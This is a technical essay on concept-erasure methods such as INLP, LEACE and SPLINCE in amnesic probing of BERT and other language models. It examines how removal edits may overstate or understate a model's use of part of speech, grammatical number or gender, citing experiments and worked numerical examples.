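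A further experiment by Nikoulina and colleagues suggests that overremoval accounts for some of the damage. They started with the 48 OntoNotes tags and repeatedly merged the two rarest into one, making the labelling coarser each time. As expected, removing a more informative labelling raised the loss more. But the slope of this relationship changed abruptly at the point where the most common class switched from the merged tag to singular nouns. The researchers attribute the change to a sharp drop in majority-class accuracy at that point, which meant that INLP needed many more rounds to reach it and did more damage. If they are right, the stopping rule affects the measured damage even after retraining, and the surplus rounds permanently destroy some information.

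### Labels after random removal

The other missing comparison is to remove random directions, attach the true labels and retrain. Neither Elazar and colleagues nor Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report it.

The standard control for c-pos removes 240 random directions. These do not single out part of speech, so if giving the labels back raised accuracy by more than it does on unedited representations, the extra gain would come from repairing generic damage. If accuracy rose to about 96.6%, the level INLP reaches for c-pos, then retraining with labels would produce that recovery after any edit of this size, and the control would provide no evidence that INLP had been selective. If accuracy stayed clearly lower, INLP's recovery would be better evidence that its directions mostly encoded part of speech.

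A further control would be a run with shuffled labels, where each token gets a randomly chosen label vector. This gives the output layer the same number of extra weights but no information about the word, so the difference from the run with true labels would measure what the labels themselves restore.

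## Could a smaller removal understate how much the model uses the concept?

A smaller removal can understate how much a model uses a concept. Mean projection and LEACE guarantee only that a linear classifier cannot detect the concept in the data used to fit them. BERT could still use nonlinear traces, rebuild the concept in later layers, or use differences within subgroups that cancel out in the overall means. If so, the losses of 3.9 and 6.5 points after removing coarse part of speech (c-pos) with LEACE would understate how much BERT uses it. INLP's surplus rounds would be justified if they closed these gaps, but there is little evidence that they reliably do.

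### Nonlinear traces

Two classes can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that along one direction, half the nouns are at −3, the other half are at 3, and all the determiners are at 0. Distance from zero separates the classes perfectly, but both means are zero, so mean projection and LEACE don't remove the direction. A least-squares probe gives it no weight, so INLP stops without removing it either.

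BERT could use this pattern without a nonlinear layer, because it picks the highest-scoring of many words. Suppose x is the position along the direction, one noun scores x, another scores −x, and "the" always scores 1. Each score is linear in x, but BERT picks the first noun when x is 3, the second when x is −3, and "the" when x is 0. BERT's output head also contains a small nonlinear network, which could use more complicated traces.

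In GloVe vectors, INLP's extra rounds did not help remove nonlinear traces of gender. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this, a small neural network predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nonlinear traces can be just as strong in image models. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four models' representations of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers then averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, where 0.5 is chance, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

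These tests train a new network on the edited vectors, so they show that information remains, but not that a frozen model uses it.

### Recovery in later layers

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, BERT largely rebuilt it, at least in the non-masked setting. They left dependency labels and fine part of speech out of these experiments because removing them would have meant removing too many dimensions.

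In the masked setting, recovery was worse after edits to the lower layers than to the upper ones. When INLP removed c-pos from layer 2, probes on the later layers reached only 32.7% to 42.1% accuracy, compared with 31.76% for always guessing the most common class.

The difference may arise because BERT's input includes the word in the non-masked setting. If the word's identity survives the edit, later layers can recover its part of speech. When the word is masked, BERT has to infer its part of speech from context, and the edit to layer 2 may interrupt that process.

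INLP's extra rounds did not prevent BERT from recovering the removed information in the non-masked setting. They may have helped prevent this in the masked setting, but they may also have destroyed other information that BERT needed for the inference. Elazar and colleagues did not control for the number of dimensions removed at each layer and had no smaller edit for comparison.

When an edit removes part of speech from an early layer, later layers can therefore rebuild it and hide the model's use of it. This matters less for the main BERT comparison, where the edits come after the last layer and only the output head remains.

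### Differences within subgroups

Class means can be equal over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. In the earlier example, the representation is (t, c), and the task label t and concept label c agree in 80% of cases. The table shows, up to a constant factor, the value left after mean projection for each combination of t and c.

| Task label t | Concept label c | Share of cases | t − 0.6c |
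|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 40% | 0.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | 10% | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 40% | −0.4 |

The value averages zero for both concept classes, so linear guarding holds. But among cases with the same task label, the value determines the concept exactly. INLP's second round would remove this trace by deleting the last remaining dimension, which would also remove the task label.

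He and colleagues call such traces *conditional leakage* and prove that they are unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated and the edit keeps a linear task signal. For a concept z and a task label w, both coded 0 or 1, the covariance between the representation x and the concept splits into three parts:

Cov(x, z) = (1 − q)s₀ + qs₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here q is the share of cases with w = 1. Within each task group, s is the covariance between the representation and the concept, ρ is the share of cases with the concept, and μ is the mean representation. Linear guarding makes the left side zero. If μ and ρ still differ between the task groups, the last term is not zero, so at least one of the covariances within the groups must be nonzero to cancel it.

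He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit. But on new images, classifiers that also received the diagnosis scored 0.771 within the diagnosis groups, down from 0.870 before the edit.

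Most of that score came from nonlinear traces. A linear classifier given the diagnosis scored 0.606, partly because of sampling error. A follow-up analysis removed this error by fitting LEACE on the released vectors themselves, and the linear scores were then 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each group lowered them to 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leakage that the theorem predicts therefore did occur, but it was modest.

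Those experiments did not include INLP, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues give some evidence on whether its extra rounds help. Using biographies, they measured how much better a classifier recognised each profession for one gender than for the other. On BERT vectors, INLP reduced this gap by 64.3% and mean projection by 52.2%, with similar accuracy for professions. This is the best sign that extra rounds can remove traces that a smaller edit leaves. But mean projection reduced the gap more on FastText vectors (49.5%, against 43.4% for INLP) and on simple word indicators (99.4%, against 35%).

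For part of speech in BERT, the relevant subgroups might be words of similar frequency or words in similar contexts. Equalising the class means within five frequency bands would remove at most 5 × 11 = 55 dimensions for c-pos, far fewer than the roughly 200 that INLP removes. Comparing the damage from this edit with that from ordinary LEACE would show whether BERT uses the differences within bands that ordinary LEACE leaves.

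### Scoring what an edit removes and what it spares

Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They masked the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" and checked whether BERT preferred "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the nearer noun, "keys", unchanged.

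Separate *validation probes*, trained on unedited vectors from other sentences, predicted both properties after each edit. For a removal, *completeness* is

1 − (k/(k − 1)) × d,

where k is the number of possible values and d is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities for all values. With two values, a probe that is still 90% sure of "singular" gives a score of 0.2. *Selectivity* is one minus the change in the probe's probabilities for the other property, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low.

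The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in BERT's last layer. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves each vector across their boundaries instead of deleting the directions. FGSM changes the vector along the gradient of a small neural network that predicts number.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
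| R-LACE, 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Canby and colleagues tried up to 40 directions for INLP, and 8 gave the best balance. A few rounds beyond the first therefore helped, which is expected if INLP's first direction does not match the difference between the class means. Further rounds did not raise reliability, and completeness with 8 directions was only a third.

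Completeness can be low even when little of the concept remains. In the test data, 69.8% of the subjects were singular. If a probe gave "singular" a probability of 69.8% for every sentence, completeness would be only 0.60, even though the probe could no longer distinguish singular from plural. If it gave 95% for every sentence, completeness would be 0.10. Canby and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the probes were not trained on vectors without number information and may respond to them unpredictably.

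AlterRep had a much larger effect on behaviour than INLP. At most settings, it lowered BERT's accuracy on the verbs from 98.62% to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that BERT uses something along INLP's directions to choose the verb. But the size of the effect can't be compared with that of a removal, because reversing the grammatical number can make every answer wrong, whereas deleting it perfectly would leave BERT guessing, with about 50% accuracy, or 70% if it always chose the singular.

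Linear edits may leave more of a concept behind in earlier layers. The methods based on neural-network probes were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while INLP and R-LACE were the least reliable in nearly every layer. If BERT encodes grammatical number nonlinearly in the earlier layers, extra rounds of linear removal are a poor way to remove it.

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) used the same scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Their method needs no probe. To change "is" to "are", it moves the vector in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" relative to "is". They report higher reliability than earlier methods. But an edit that directly raises the score of the desired word will change the model's answer whether or not the model normally uses grammatical number, so the method is better suited to steering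 a model than to testing what it uses.

### When removing the answer changes almost nothing

Removal most clearly understates use in Rozanova and colleagues' study of natural language inference, where the correct answer depends on only two features, the relation between two phrases and the effect of the surrounding sentence. They removed each feature from the final vector of five BERT and RoBERTa models, as well as every combination of the two, and finally the correct answer itself.

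The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two models that did best on the test. Both are versions of RoBERTa with extra training, and each started at about 80% accuracy.

| Property removed | Model A, probe | Model A, task | Model B, probe | Model B, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between phrases | −40.35 | +0.06 | −36.49 | +0.11 |
| Effect of the surrounding sentence | −46.22 | −0.09 | −43.28 | 0.00 |
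| Both features combined | −43.95 | +0.32 | −49.56 | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | −37.49 | −1.57 | −24.94 | −16.53 |

Removing the correct answer lowered model A's accuracy by less than two points, even though the model clearly uses information about the answer.

Rozanova and colleagues blame redundancy in the vectors. They set aside nonlinear traces of the answer because they treat the final classification layer as linear, but their results are evidence against that assumption. After the edit, model A still had 78% accuracy, while a new linear probe could predict the answer from the same vectors only 41% of the time. If everything after the edit were linear, it would amount to a linear classifier, and the probe should have been able to do about as well. RoBERTa's standard classification head has a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, so model A may have used nonlinear traces. Alternatively,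 the probes may have missed a remaining linear signal.

The results for two weaker BERT models provide little evidence about whether those models use the concept. The probe's accuracy for the correct answer changed by less than half a point, so INLP had apparently removed almost nothing.

Mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP found, gave a clearer result. With the correct answer or the combined features, keeping a few of these directions restored accuracy much faster than keeping random ones. These directions can therefore be enough for the task without being necessary, and amnesic probing tests only whether they are necessary.

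INLP had already run until its probes could no longer predict the concept, so its usual stopping rule did not solve the problem. Removing many more directions would eventually lower accuracy, but so would removing random ones. For c-pos in BERT, even LEACE causes a clear loss of accuracy, so BERT does use part of speech, though how much remains uncertain.

### How preserving the task can hide use of a concept

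SPLINCE, introduced by Holstege and colleagues, tries to avoid collateral damage by protecting information about the main task. It removes the same directions as LEACE but adds a constraint on where the points end up. If z is the concept and y is the task label, the projection P must satisfy

P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

SPLINCE uses a projection that linearly guards the concept and leaves the covariance between the representation and the task label unchanged. Among the projections that do both, it uses the one that moves the points least in mean squared distance.

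The second condition can hide the effect that amnesic probing is meant to measure. For example, a frozen output layer on the earlier representation (t, c) might predict the task label t from the sign of c alone. It would then rely entirely on the concept and be right 80% of the time.

| Edit | Representation afterwards | Accuracy of the frozen layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (t, c) | 80% |
| LEACE | (t − 0.6c, 0) | 50% |
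| Mean projection | (t − 0.6c) × (1, −0.6)/1.36 | 0% |
| SPLINCE | (t − 0.6c) × (1, 0.6)/0.64 | 100% |

LEACE reduces the layer's accuracy to chance, as it should for a layer that used only the concept. Mean projection reverses the sign of the second coordinate relative to the task label, which makes every prediction wrong. SPLINCE puts task information where the concept was, so accuracy rises. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude from this that the layer had not used the concept.

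Holstege and colleagues found a similar rise in two Llama models when they used SPLINCE to remove gender stereotypes while protecting factual gender. The factor by which factual gender raises the odds of "he" rose from 15.7 to 24.3 in Llama 2 7B and from 20.2 to 33.2 in Llama 2 13B, but fell from 19.0 to 13.4 in Llama 3 8B. Making a model rely more on facts may be welcome when the aim is to reduce bias, but in an amnesic probe the same increase could offset the loss from removing the concept.

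SPLINCE is also hard to apply when the concept is part of speech and the task is word prediction. If every word belonged to only one part of speech, the covariance between the representation and "noun" would be the sum of its covariances with the individual nouns. Preserving the covariance with every word would then preserve the covariance with "noun", which the first condition sets to zero. Some words belong to several parts of speech, but with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and only 768 dimensions, the two conditions would almost certainly still conflict. A researcher would have to protect a narrower task label, and that choice would partly determine how much use of part of speech the test could detect.
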